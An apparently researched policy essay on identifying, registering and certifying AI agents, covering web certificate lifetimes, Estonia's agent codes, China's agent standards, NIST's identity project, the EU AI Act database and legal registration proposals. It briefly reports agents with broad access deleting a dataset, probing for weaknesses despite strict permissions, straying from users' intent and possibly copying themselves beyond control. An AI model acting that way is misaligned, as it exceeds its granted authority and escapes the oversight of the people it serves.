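Software could use a verified identity better than people did. The two Stripes would have different LEIs, the codes in GLEIF's credentials, and a program would compare the codes every time without confusing the companies. But it would first need the right code. If a traveller tells an agent to "pay Stripe", the agent must find the code for that name, and Carroll's trick could work at that step. The airline would also need a rule for missing credentials. If it sells tickets to unidentified agents on the same terms, identifying agents achieves no more than displaying the company's name did in Chrome.

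### Let's Encrypt: certificates for everyone, including fraudsters

Until 2015, most certificates cost money and were somewhat hard to install, and many websites didn't use encryption. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, then began issuing them free and automatically. Its check is much like the one GoDaddy makes on an agent's domain. The website's software publishes a random value from Let's Encrypt, either on the website or in the domain's DNS records, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate once it finds the value there, without anyone checking a company register.

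Let's Encrypt reported that the share of web pages loaded over encrypted connections rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. Browser warnings about unencrypted sites also contributed, but free certificates made it reasonable to show them to everyone.

A fraudster can pass the same check, because a fraudster does control the domain of a fraudulent website. In March 2017 Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, which sells certificates and so had a commercial interest, counted 15,270 Let's Encrypt certificates with "PayPal" in the name. From a sample, he estimated that about 97% were for phishing sites. The certificates were accurate, but many people took the browser's padlock as a sign of an honest business, when it showed only an encrypted connection to the named domain. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral icon in 2023.

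Let's Encrypt has argued that CAs are poorly placed to police websites, since they see a domain name and not what the site does later. That seems right, because a CA that judged content would be slower and more expensive, would make mistakes, and could still be fooled by a site that changed after the check.

An agent registry that wants many members should probably keep its domain check just as cheap. It should also avoid words such as "trusted" for an agent that has only passed that check. But the case for issuing to everyone is weaker for agents than for websites. A web certificate is useful even if nobody asks who owns the website, because it stops others on the network from reading the traffic. The shopping agent's connection to the airline is already encrypted with the airline's certificate, so registering the agent adds only identification. Registration therefore does little unless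 someone uses that identification to recognise good operators or pursue bad ones.

### Revocation and the move to short lifetimes

If someone steals a website's private key, the CA can revoke the certificate, and browsers can check with the CA whether a certificate has been revoked. For years, most browsers accepted the certificate if the CA's server didn't respond, because otherwise a fault at one CA would have cut off thousands of websites. An attacker who controlled the victim's connection could therefore block the check and keep using the stolen key. The CA/Browser Forum adds that these checks slow pages down, because one page may load material from many domains, each with its own certificate.

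CAs such as Entrust were also slow to revoke certificates, because revocation can break a paying customer's website. Even Let's Encrypt, whose customers pay nothing, found revocation difficult. At the end of February 2020 it discovered a fault in its check that domain owners permitted it to issue certificates. Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations* reports that Let's Encrypt revoked 1,706,505 affected certificates by the deadline of 5 March but left another 1,003,596, because a large share were still in use. Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days, and by 29 May the remaining ones had all expired or been revoked.

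Expiry has the advantage that nobody has to decide anything or answer a query, because the browser compares the date in the certificate with its own clock. The CA/Browser Forum describes certificates as "representations of a point in time state of reality", which become less reliable as time passes. Its 2025 ballot therefore cut their maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 in stages, with 25 CAs and all four browser makers in favour, five CAs abstaining and nobody against. DigiCert gives the dates of the stages. The last column of the table shows how many actions a thief could take with a newly issued credential before it expired, at one per second, if nobody revoked it.

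| Maximum lifetime | Where it applies | Actions before expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Web certificates issued before 15 March 2026 | 34.4 million |
| 200 days | Web certificates issued now | 17.3 million |
| 100 days | Web certificates from 15 March 2027 | 8.64 million |
| 47 days | Web certificates from 15 March 2029 | 4.06 million |
| 6 days | An option at Let's Encrypt | 518,400 |
| 5 minutes | Some proposed agent credentials | 300 |

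*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says Let's Encrypt will reduce its own maximum certificate lifetime to 45 days by February 2028. A new certificate is of little use if it rests on an old check of who controls the domain, so the ballot also limits how long a CA can rely on that check, eventually to ten days. Let's Encrypt plans to limit this to seven hours.

A 47-day lifetime is far too long for an agent's credential. A person who steals a website's key usually has to redirect visitors before the key is useful, but a stolen agent credential can be used to send requests at machine speed. Cutting the lifetime to five minutes reduces the number of possible actions by a factor of more than 13,000, but only if the thief can't renew the credential. If the thief has taken over the agent itself, or the key it uses to request new credentials, the agent's software will keep fetching fresh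 ones until somebody cuts it off. Even at one action per second, five minutes allows 300 actions, and a single action can buy a 400-euro ticket or delete a customer's records, so each credential also needs limits on what it permits.

As with NANDA's credentials, very short lifetimes also leave agents dependent on the issuer's servers. Ten million agents with five-minute credentials would need at least 2.88 billion new credentials a day, or about 33,000 a second. A website with a 47-day certificate can renew it two weeks early, so an outage hardly affects it. A reasonable compromise is to let the certificate that names the operator last for weeks, and to grant permission to spend money or change records through credentials that last minutes. During an outage, an airline could still recognise the operator and let its agents search for fares, while refusing purchases.

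Renewal works well on the web because a domain is stable and has one registered holder at a time, and a computer can check who controls it in seconds. An agent, as Arbel and colleagues point out, can copy itself or split into several. Its behaviour can also change after it reads a web page, and checking that behaviour is slow. If a certifier repeated a 300-booking test every seven hours, as Let's Encrypt plans to repeat its domain checks, it would need more than 1,000 test bookings a day for each agent. If it instead renewed the certificate every five minutes without repeating the test, it would still be relying on the old result.

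## What are governments building to identify agents?

Browser makers could discipline certificate authorities because they controlled the software most people used. Governments can instead make rules for everyone in a country, and they already keep the official records of people and companies. Estonia, China and the United States have begun work on identifying agents, though none of their schemes is compulsory yet. The three countries differ on what an ID should identify. Estonia's code would lead to the person behind the agent, China plans a code for each agent, and the American work mostly concerns agents that an organisation runs itself.

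### Estonia's personal code

Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code. Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that state registries, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under it. The code appears on invoices and class lists, but a stranger can't log in or sign with it alone, because both also require the person's ID card, or a phone-based equivalent, and a PIN. Ilves compares the code to an address rather than a lock. Estonians log in with these electronic identities nearly 500 million times a year and make more than 100 million legally binding signatures.

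The codes also make it easy to act for someone else. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in as herself, and the tax board's system holds a record, called a mandate, of what the company allows her to do. A mandate contains the codes of the person or company granting authority and the one receiving it, the scope of the authority and its end date. Ilves found at least 191 permissions that he could grant for tax and customs reporting alone. Similar arrangements let a parent see a child's prescriptions, or let a company have one employee prepare payments while only a board member approves the large ones.

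An AI bookkeeping agent has no identification code, so nobody can name it in a mandate. To have it file a tax return, an owner has to let it use her own login, and the tax board sees only her. If she used a human accountant, the tax board would know that someone else was acting, what she had allowed and when the permission ended.

### From a machine identity to one agent code

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister announced a plan to give AI agents official digital identities. The government wanted people and companies to be able to automate work without giving an agent access to all their data, according to Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026). Bloomberg reported in a headline that Estonia would grant "AI bots legal rights", but Ilves says that was never the aim.

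In August, Ilves described the design under discussion, stressing that this was his personal view, not government policy. A person would apply for a "linked machine identity", a number in the same format as the personal code but probably beginning with 9, which no personal code does. A separate register would tie the number to its owner. The number wouldn't stand for a particular agent. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka's argument that one person may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on any given day and needs a single identity they can all use.

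Like any ID that names only the principal, the number wouldn't distinguish between two agents with the same owner. If a bookkeeping agent and a shopping agent both used it, a mandate to file taxes would cover both, and the tax board couldn't tell which had filed a false return. To tell them apart, the system would need to link the number to each agent and its permissions, as Ilves expects it to, and somebody would have to keep those links up to date.

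By October the government had narrowed the plan. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which draws on the public broadcaster ERR, the original plan let both people and companies register several agents each. The draft let only individuals register, with one agent each, until the government had seen how the system worked. A small trial is easier to correct, but this one would exclude companies, which already use mandates heavily and have the most bookkeeping to automate. The one-agent limit also fits badly with Kotka's argument, unless a person can use the same code for whatever software they run.

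Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that Liina Vahtras, the minister for economic affairs and industry, presented the bill, which would amend the Public Information Act to let people register a unique agent code. It becomes law only if parliament passes it.

### Would a code make anything safer?

Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism of the October draft. It called the proposal incomplete and contradictory, warned that it could be dangerous if adopted as written, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry approved it by the deadline, but the State Chancellery, which supports the government's work, did.

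Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told ERR that registration alone wouldn't make an agent secure. The agent would also have to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person does with an ID card. Anyone may know an Estonian code, so using one doesn't prove identity. The table shows three ways a bookkeeping agent could reach the tax board.

| What the agent uses | What the tax board learns | What an attacker needs |
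|---|---|---|
| The owner's login | Someone used the owner's login | The owner's card or phone, and the PIN |
| The owner's login, plus an agent code | The same, and that an agent is acting, if the agent is honest enough to give the code | The same, since the attacker can leave the code out |
| A key of its own, tied to the agent code and a mandate | A registered agent is acting, for whom and within what limits | The agent's key, which allows only what the mandate permits |

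In the second case the code adds information but no security. Ansper is asking for the third.

He also warned that an agent with weaker security than an ID card could lower overall security if its user gave it broad authority. An attacker would go after the agent instead of the card. This will be hard to avoid, because an ID card is safe partly because its owner has to enter a PIN, and an agent that works at night has nobody to enter one. Its software must be able to use the key at any time, so anyone who takes over the software can use the key too. The best protection is probably to limit the agent's authority, for example by letting it prepare a tax return but not submit it. Estonia's detailed permissions are well suited to this.

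Vahtras replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. That should reassure anyone who saw the plan as a step towards legal personhood, including the former minister who wrote that Estonia was preparing to create an official non-human member of society. But the reply doesn't answer Ansper's question of how a service could know that the right agent was using a code. Even Vahtras's more modest aim depends on the answer. If a customer regrets a purchase and blames an agent, a record that an agent made it is useful only if the customer couldn't have entered the code personally.

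Vahtras argued for state regulation with the example of an agent that finds a cheap flight, chooses a seat and pays with its user's credit card details. The code would do little to control how the agent used the card, so the traveller would still need something like a payment mandate with a spending limit, and the airline would have to ask for it. The shared register would let the authorities check whom an agent is acting for, but a foreign airline would need access to the register, or a signed statement from it, to do the same.

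### China's seven documents

China began with technical standards. On 26 June 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees national standards, announced seven documents, numbered GB/Z 185, on how agents should connect to each other. Yicai's *中国发布首个智能体互联国家标准体系* (2026) reports how Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, explained them at the launch.

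| Part | Subject | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall architecture | The general design |
| 2 and 3 | Identity codes and identity management | Showing who an agent is, so that others can recognise and trust it |
| 4 | Agent description | Stating what an agent can do |
| 5 | Agent discovery | Matching agents with those that need them |
| 6 and 7 | Interaction and use of tools | Letting agents work together and call outside tools |

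Fan compared the code to a digital identity card for each agent. The plan is broader than Estonia's because it combines the functions of an identity registry, an agent card and a search directory. Zhu Meina, a standards official at the regulator, gave three reasons for it: agents from different suppliers can't easily work together, companies waste money building the same connections repeatedly, and agents have no common system of identification and tracing, which makes impersonation and data leaks easier. Xinhua's notice, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (卢, 2026), also mentions a single method of authentication and tracing of the whole process.

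*AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites the state broadcaster CCTV as saying that the aim is a unified identity framework for all AI agents. Joining is voluntary for now, since the Z in GB/Z marks a guidance document. Zhu said the regulator chose guidance because the industry is still developing, and guidance can accommodate several technical approaches and leave room for trial and error. She said the regulator would make the standards on identity codes mandatory when the time was right, but gave no date. Standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them are also on the way.

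Companies have already begun to use the documents. More than 70 companies, universities and research institutes helped write them and built a prototype that tested the core functions. Fan Bin of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said at the launch that more than 100 companies had joined an initiative to develop and share agent protocols, and more than 50 were running pilots. These figures show that large companies are interested, but they don't show how many agents have codes or whether any service turns away agents without one.

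A code's value depends on who issues it and what they check first. Yicai's account of the launch doesn't name an issuer or list what an agent's owner would have to register. If suppliers issue codes to their own agents without an outside check, a Chinese airline would learn little more from a code than from an A2A agent card. If an official body first checks each application against the company register, the airline would learn which company to hold responsible. The promise of tracing suggests that someone will keep a record connecting codes to owners, but that record might be available to investigators and not to the airline.

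What counts as one agent also matters. The shopping agent with 17 subagents could need one code or 18, and an investigator looking for the subagent that blocked 40 seats would need each subagent to have its own. If suppliers had to apply for each code in advance, they couldn't start subagents in seconds, so a workable system would probably have to let the main agent's platform issue the subagents' codes.

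Making the codes mandatory would change what a missing code means. At present, an airline that refused every agent without a code would turn away many lawful ones. Under a mandatory standard, a missing code would itself be a reason for suspicion, at least for Chinese agents that a website had recognised as agents. (China's compulsory filing of certain algorithms is a separate system.)

### The American standards project

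The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary technical guidelines that many private companies follow. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 5 February 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds sample systems with companies, would run the project. NIST asked the public what information an agent's identity must include, and whether that information should be fixed or depend on the agent's task. It has no plan for a national register of agents.

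The paper drew more than 600 formal responses by the 2 April deadline, according to the conference talk announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, nine months after the paper appeared, the announcement still referred to the centre's planned project.

According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project doesn't aim to identify or control outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. It would help the airline manage its own customer service agent, but not recognise a stranger's shopping agent, which is the case that concerns the airline most.

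NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, based partly on the public comments, argues that companies are repeating old mistakes in their hurry to use agents. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The table lists the shortcuts that NIST criticises.

| Shortcut | What can go wrong | Remedies that NIST describes |
|---|---|---|
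| A user gives the agent a password | Nobody can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's | A separate credential, linked to the user |
| The agent carries a long-lived key | Anyone who finds the key in a file or log can use it | Short-lived tokens that work for one service and only with the right private key |
| The agent has broad access | It tries an unexpected route and deletes a dataset | Permissions for one task, which shrink when the agent passes work on |
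| The agent runs under an employee's account on the employee's computer | It can do whatever the employee can, and the company can't easily keep a list of its agents | A sandbox or other confined environment |
| The agent constantly asks for approval | The employee clicks "allow" without reading | Approval of a plan in advance |

For example, an employee might want an agent to file her travel expenses. If she gives it her password, the company's records show only that she filed them, and the agent can also read her payslips. If the company follows NIST's advice, the agent has its own identifier and receives a token that lasts a few minutes and works only in the expenses system. The records then show that this agent filed the claim on her behalf, and the company can withdraw the agent's access without locking her out.

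The standards for most of this already exist. NIST mentions OAuth and SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs their own short-lived credentials. In September it also completed its guidelines on tokens, which should help organisations keep them from attackers (NIST, 2026). The advice is good, but several commenters on the blog post objected that it doesn't go far enough. One pointed out that an agent may change tools, use new data or pass work to another agent after it has received permission. The agent can then stray from what its user wanted even though every identity and permission is valid. NIST accepts part of this, noting that agents can behave unpredictably and may look for weaknesses even when their permissions are strict. Tokens that carry the original purpose from one agent to the next would limit this, though they wouldn't help if the first agent had misunderstood its task.

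NIST considers consumers' agents a harder problem, because a business has little or no control over how its customers' agents identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance is working on credentials that link agents to their users' identities, but NIST describes this work as early. It adds that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. An airline could follow this advice by making it easy for customers to give an agent limited access. United instead bars agents that lack its written permission, so sharing a password remains the easiest option for a determined customer.

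The second post in NIST's series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. According to the first post, it would cover the principles of identity and authorisation that a lasting design needs. Such tenets can influence what companies build and what large customers ask of their suppliers, but they don't create a record outsiders can consult, and nobody has to prove that a product follows them.

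### Birth certificates for the intelligence agencies' agents

Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, has a more immediate need, because he has to deal with agents that may request and process sensitive information across several agencies. For years, agencies have moved towards "zero trust", an approach to security in which systems trust no user or device automatically and give each as little access as possible. According to PYMNTS, Cossa told a defence conference in August that agents had turned this "on its head", because people now give an agent everything it needs to work independently.

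He would start with a common identity system, in effect a digital birth certificate for people, devices and agents, and use that identity to decide what each agent may do. A shared system would avoid much duplicated work. If 20 agencies each issued their own agent credentials, 190 pairs of agencies would need a way to check each other's. With a single issuer, each agency would need to learn only one method.

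A birth certificate records facts that never change, such as a date and the parents' names. An agent's model, tools and instructions can all change, so the agencies would also need a current record of its configuration. Identifying an agent also doesn't reduce its access. If staff continue to give agents access to everything they might need, a common identity system will show which agent misused secret files, but only afterwards.

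Cossa said his office had invested in an identity service for the whole intelligence community and planned to begin pilots in working environments in the autumn.

### The four projects compared

| Project | What it identifies | Compulsory? | Who holds the record | What a relying party could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | The agent acting for a person, with one code per person | No | A shared register | Whose agent it is, if the service can consult the register and the agent can prove that the code is its own |
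| China's identity codes | Each agent | Not yet, but the regulator plans mandatory standards | The launch announcement named no one | The agent's identity and its stated abilities |
| NIST's project | An organisation's own agents | No | The organisation | Inside the organisation, which agent is acting, for whom and with what permissions |
| US intelligence identity service | Agents that work in or across agencies | Undecided while pilots are planned | A service that Cossa's office is funding | Which agent is asking for information |

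The last column describes what each project is meant to provide. Estonia's project is the closest fit for a shopping agent at an airline's website, because it starts with a person and a grant of authority. But it would cover few of the airline's customers. A flight from Chicago to Lisbon may have passengers from 20 countries, and an American airline is unlikely to connect its website to 20 national registers.

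Countries agreed on a common format for passports, so a border officer can check one without knowing how the issuing country keeps its records. Agent codes would need a similar agreement, with each country signing its codes in a form that any website could verify. GLEIF's signed credentials already work roughly like this, but only for organisations. Until governments agree on something comparable for people's agents, an international airline will probably learn more about an agent from Visa, Mastercard or a company that filters its traffic than from any state.

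## Should the law require agents to be registered or certified?

Estonia's and China's identity codes for agents are still voluntary, but the EU and China already have compulsory registers for some AI systems. Those registers exist to control products that could harm or influence many people, and they cover an agent only if it does that kind of work. Several legal scholars want to go further and require agents to register before they can trade.

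### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has special rules for "high-risk" systems, including many for schools, law enforcement and managing workers. A company that provides such a system must enter it in a central database before anyone uses it. Most entries are public under the European Commission's *Article 71*, but those for systems still in real-world testing stay closed unless the provider agrees to open them. Public bodies must also register the high-risk systems they use, but private companies don't have to register the ones they use, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

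If 500 private employers use one vendor's agent to sort job applications, the database will contain only one entry, from the vendor. A rejected applicant could learn that the product exists but not which employers use it.

Under *Article 49, EU AI Act*, some security-related systems, such as those for policing and border control, go into sections of the EU database that only the Commission and national authorities can read. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity, go into national registers instead.

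A provider that decides its system poses no significant risk, even though it works in a listed area, must still register it. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the Commission's proposal to drop this duty, but civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the duty but removes two items from the form. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows that these were the provider's summary of its reasons and the countries where it offers the system. The public will be able to see which exemption a provider claims, but only the authorities can ask for the assessment behind it.

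The same law changed the timetable, and the dates no longer fit together:

| Part of the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|
| Duty to register | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| Opening of the database | Second half of 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in listed fields | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not the separate article on registration. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, notes that companies may still have had to register by August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* describes the duty as formally applicable. But enforcement before December 2027 seems unlikely, because the registration database hasn't opened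 and the definition of a high-risk system doesn't apply yet.

The European Commission has put a proof of concept of its *High-Risk AI Systems Database* online. On the home page, the Commission promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", but the database can't provide that while private users don't register.

There is no evidence yet of what the database achieves. It will cover the hiring agent but not an ordinary shopping agent, which works in none of the listed fields. The hiring agent's entry will describe a product and contain no public key, so a website couldn't use it to check who sent a request. Regulators and campaigners will probably find the database more useful than businesses that deal with agents will.

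### China's filings

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, sets out China's filing rules. Since March 2022, providers have had to file a recommendation algorithm and carry out a security assessment if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In 2023 the government extended filing to services with similar influence that generate text, voices, images or virtual characters. Because the test is influence over the public, a company wouldn't normally need to file an internal purchasing agent, however much money the agent controlled.

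An algorithm filing contains the provider's name, the type of algorithm, its field of use and the provider's own assessment report. Generative AI services also go through a more demanding review by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. A 2024 technical document for that review required providers to ask the model at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. This test suits a chatbot, but it shows little about whether an agent will take the right actions, such as buying the correct ticket.

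By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed China's national filing and 435 applications had registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists another 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert gives 72 more filings and 49 more registrations for March and April. That brings the totals to about 868 services and 530 applications by the end of April.

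Local registration matters more for agents because it covers applications that call a model whose provider has already filed. A shopping agent built on such a model would probably need only this lighter registration, if it had to register at all. The entry would name the service, not a particular copy of the agent.

These counts show that many companies comply, but not that filing makes their services safer. In July 2026 the law firm Merits & Tree reported in its newsletter, *人工智能月刊*, that the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, about ten times the number of entries in the register. Some of those products may have filed correctly and broken other rules, so the figure doesn't measure evasion. But it suggests that the regulator can't rely on the register alone and has to look for violations itself.

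### A company for agents to run

Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, owned by humans and run by AI agents, that would make the registry central to every transaction.

1. The company behind the shopping agent registers an algorithmic corporation and names its human owners.
2. A national registry records the owners and the corporation's public keys.
3. The owners give the corporation's digital certificate to an AI manager, which grants narrower permissions to other agents.
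4. The shopping agent sends the airline a signed credential. The airline checks it against the registry's keys and confirms that the permission covers a $900 ticket.
5. If the agent causes a loss, the airline sues the corporation, and investigators can find the owners.

The airline wouldn't ordinarily learn the owners' names. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, in which the merchant confirms that the card is valid while the bank knows whose it is. They think US states could create the registry by extending their existing company registers. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software. Those organisations often use blockchains, but Arbel and colleagues would avoid them because they favour anonymity, and the registry exists to connect agents to known people.

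They also suggest that the registry could publish each agent's permissions, such as a limit of $10,000, a particular market and an end date. This would remove a source of disputes, since a company that deals with another firm's employee today can't easily tell what the employee may agree to. But a seller that can look up a buyer's limit also knows how much the buyer could pay. An airline that saw the traveller's $900 limit would have less reason to offer a seat for $600. The registry should therefore report only whether a proposed transaction is within the agent's permissions.

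A second weakness is that the corporation may be unable to pay its victims. Owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. For other harm, the victim would presumably have to rely on the corporation's own assets, which owners could keep small. Arbel and colleagues expect cautious businesses to turn away corporations that couldn't pay for the damage they might cause. That would protect an airline, but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no chance to turn the corporation away. The law would probably need to require insurance, as it does for drivers.

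Arbel and colleagues give four reasons for making registration compulsory. First, strangers such as the pedestrian never choose whom to deal with, so they can't insist on a registered agent. Second, dishonest agents can present false credentials. Third, some businesses, such as sellers of illegal goods, prefer customers they can't identify. Fourth, other businesses would rather not check, since checking costs money and a business that never asks can claim it didn't know.

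The law would require agents that take economically significant actions to register and show their credentials. Businesses would have to check those credentials, much as banks must check their customers' identities. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. Presenting a false credential could be a crime.

One objection is that the scheme would give badly behaved AI systems the money and legal standing to do more harm. Arbel and colleagues answer that such systems would seek resources anyway, and that a court can confiscate what a registered corporation owns. This is reasonable for property the corporation declares, but an agent planning to break the law could hide its gains elsewhere. A government that found this too risky could still adopt the registry and the duty to check, and leave all the assets with humans.

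### Registration as a condition of doing business

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors argue that agents should have to register before doing business. Company law offers a model. In most US states, a company from another state that does business without registering can't sue in the local courts until it registers, though others can still sue it.

If the same rule applied to agents, an airline could sue the company behind an unregistered shopping agent, but the company couldn't sue the airline for cancelling a ticket the agent bought. Such a rule is easy to enforce, because courts only have to dismiss claims and nobody has to search for unregistered agents. It would matter a good deal to a manufacturer whose agents sign large supply contracts, but hardly at all for a 400-euro ticket, since few people would go to court over one.

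*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes moving legal checks on agents from the courtroom to the time of the transaction. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register AI systems and data as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or company. Independent registries that owe duties to a court or regulator would keep the records. Each agent would also have a machine-readable legal document stating its authority. Before the agent acted, software would check this document and the law in force at the time. Revoking the document would end the agent's authority.

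The paper argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. It adds that if the law made companies pay for all harm their agents cause, even when the companies had been careful, they would need to limit and insure that risk. They couldn't do so if nobody could trace which agent acted for whom.

The automatic check would work better for some rules than for others. Software can easily apply a ban on payments above 10,000 euros, but a duty to act in good faith is harder to check because courts often disagree about what it requires, even after hearing all the evidence. The registry and the power to revoke would be useful without the automatic check, and they would be much easier to build. The paper lists testing in practice among its open questions.

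### What happens to an agent that never registers?

All three proposals depend on other people refusing to deal with an agent, rather than on finding the computer it runs on.

| Proposal | Who refuses an unregistered agent | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic corporation | Banks, platforms and merchants, which might otherwise share liability | Run, but without property or enforceable contracts of its own |
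| Registration as a condition of doing business | Courts, if the rule follows company law | Trade with anyone willing to deal with it |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | Organisations that admit only registered agents | Deal with organisations that don't check |

The hardest case is an agent that someone runs privately on an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, because no model provider can cut it off. Arbel and colleagues reply that every agent needs money and computing power, without which copied weights can do nothing, and that sellers would rather deal with a registered corporation because courts will enforce its contracts.

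This argument is convincing for an agent that has to rent space in a data centre, but weaker for one that runs on its owner's computer or on stolen machines. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to data centres, in which case refusing to sell them computing power would achieve much less.

Having banks refuse to serve unregistered agents has similar limits. A privately run shopping agent would probably pay with its owner's card, so the bank would see an ordinary customer payment and have no reason to refuse it. But the bank would know who the customer was, so the airline would have someone to pursue. Banks could do most to enforce registration for agents that open accounts of their own, collect money from strangers or move large sums. They could do little about an agent that breaks into computers or publishes deepfakes, because it may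 never need to make a payment.

Merchants often can't tell an agent in a customer's browser from the customer. If an airline shared liability for every unregistered agent it failed to notice, its safest response would be to make all customers prove that they were human, even though Arbel and colleagues say that people who act for themselves would face no new identity checks. The airline should therefore be liable only when it knew it was dealing with an agent or ignored clear signs of one. Some businesses would respond by looking less carefully, but broader liability would burden everyone who buys a ticket.

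Countries would have to decide which foreign registries to accept, since an agent registered in Delaware might trade with companies in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's registries if these meet minimum standards, as they already do with companies, and expect others to follow once a few large economies act. Operators might then choose the most lenient registry that everyone accepts. A country could reduce this risk by also asking foreign agents for local insurance. Local banks could block payments to local businesses from an agent without an accepted registration, but they couldn't stop it from trading entirely abroad.

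### Small developers, stale entries and false owners

The cost to small developers depends mostly on what they have to register. A service might have 100,000 customers, each starting one agent a day that then starts 17 subagents. If every agent and subagent needed its own entry, the service would make 1.8 million entries a day. If only the operator had to register, it would make one entry and could issue credentials to its agents itself.

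Even a single registration may be too much for a student who builds an agent to compare fares. Arbel and colleagues offer a lighter version that would apply only in areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. They point out that banks already face stricter identity rules than coffee shops. A spending threshold could similarly limit the requirement for shopping agents, as long as the law counted the combined spending of all of an owner's agents. Otherwise the owner could stay under the threshold by splitting a large purchase among several agents.

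Compulsory registers can also fill up with outdated entries, just as registries on public blockchains filled up with empty ones. The EU's form asks whether a system is still on the market, but a provider loses little if it forgets to update the answer. An operator has a stronger reason to keep its record correct if banks and merchants check it before each sale, because a mistake loses it sales. The law could also make entries lapse unless operators renew them every year, which would remove abandoned agents from the register without anyone having to investigate them.

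People who intend to commit crimes with agents are unlikely to register truthfully. A missing entry could be a warning sign, as a missing code could be in China if the codes became mandatory, but it wouldn't expose criminals who register under somebody else's name, for example by paying a stranger to pose as the owner. Company registers have long had this problem. A registry would need to check who really controls the business, which is slower and more expensive than checking a domain name, so it makes sense to reserve that check for agents that handle large sums.

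The best case for a legal duty to register is fairly narrow. Operators whose agents hold accounts, sign valuable contracts or move a lot of money should register, and banks and payment companies should have to check that they have done so. An agent that only searches for fares does too little harm to justify the expense.

### Compulsory certificates

A compulsory certificate requires a standard to test against, and Europe's experience shows that writing one can take years. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality. The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI in listed fields by 16 months.

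This system barely covers agents so far. The European Union added a list of technologies that outside assessors can apply to cover, and "Agentic AI" appears in the last category, for emerging technologies that don't fit elsewhere. In most of the listed fields, the provider assesses its own system anyway.

Mandatory certification has one clear advantage over voluntary certification, since good agents could no longer skip the test. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, requiring all of them to take it would cut the share of bad agents among those certified from 12.3% to 4.5%. But 450 good agents would fail and be barred from operating, and 400 bad agents would pass and receive official approval.

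The burden of mandatory certification may be acceptable for agents that prescribe medicine, where a mistake can kill someone and the buyer can't judge the quality beforehand. It is probably too great for agents that buy plane tickets, because a spending limit and a right to cancel would prevent most of the harm without anyone having to agree on a test first.

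## Who controls the registry, and who can be excluded or tracked?

Most websites will consult very few registries of agents, because judging a registry takes work and many are run by organisations the websites have never heard of. An airline can avoid this work by accepting only the largest registry, or by leaving the choice to the company that filters its traffic. Operators then apply first to the registry that most websites accept, and its longer list attracts more websites. A new registry has to attract operators while few websites accept it, and websites while it lists few agents.

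Large issuers also have lower costs, because software that checks one operator's signature can check another's for almost nothing. They see more traffic, so they can spot misbehaviour sooner. A company that already handles traffic between agents and websites has the strongest position, because it can make its own list the default.

### Cloudflare's list

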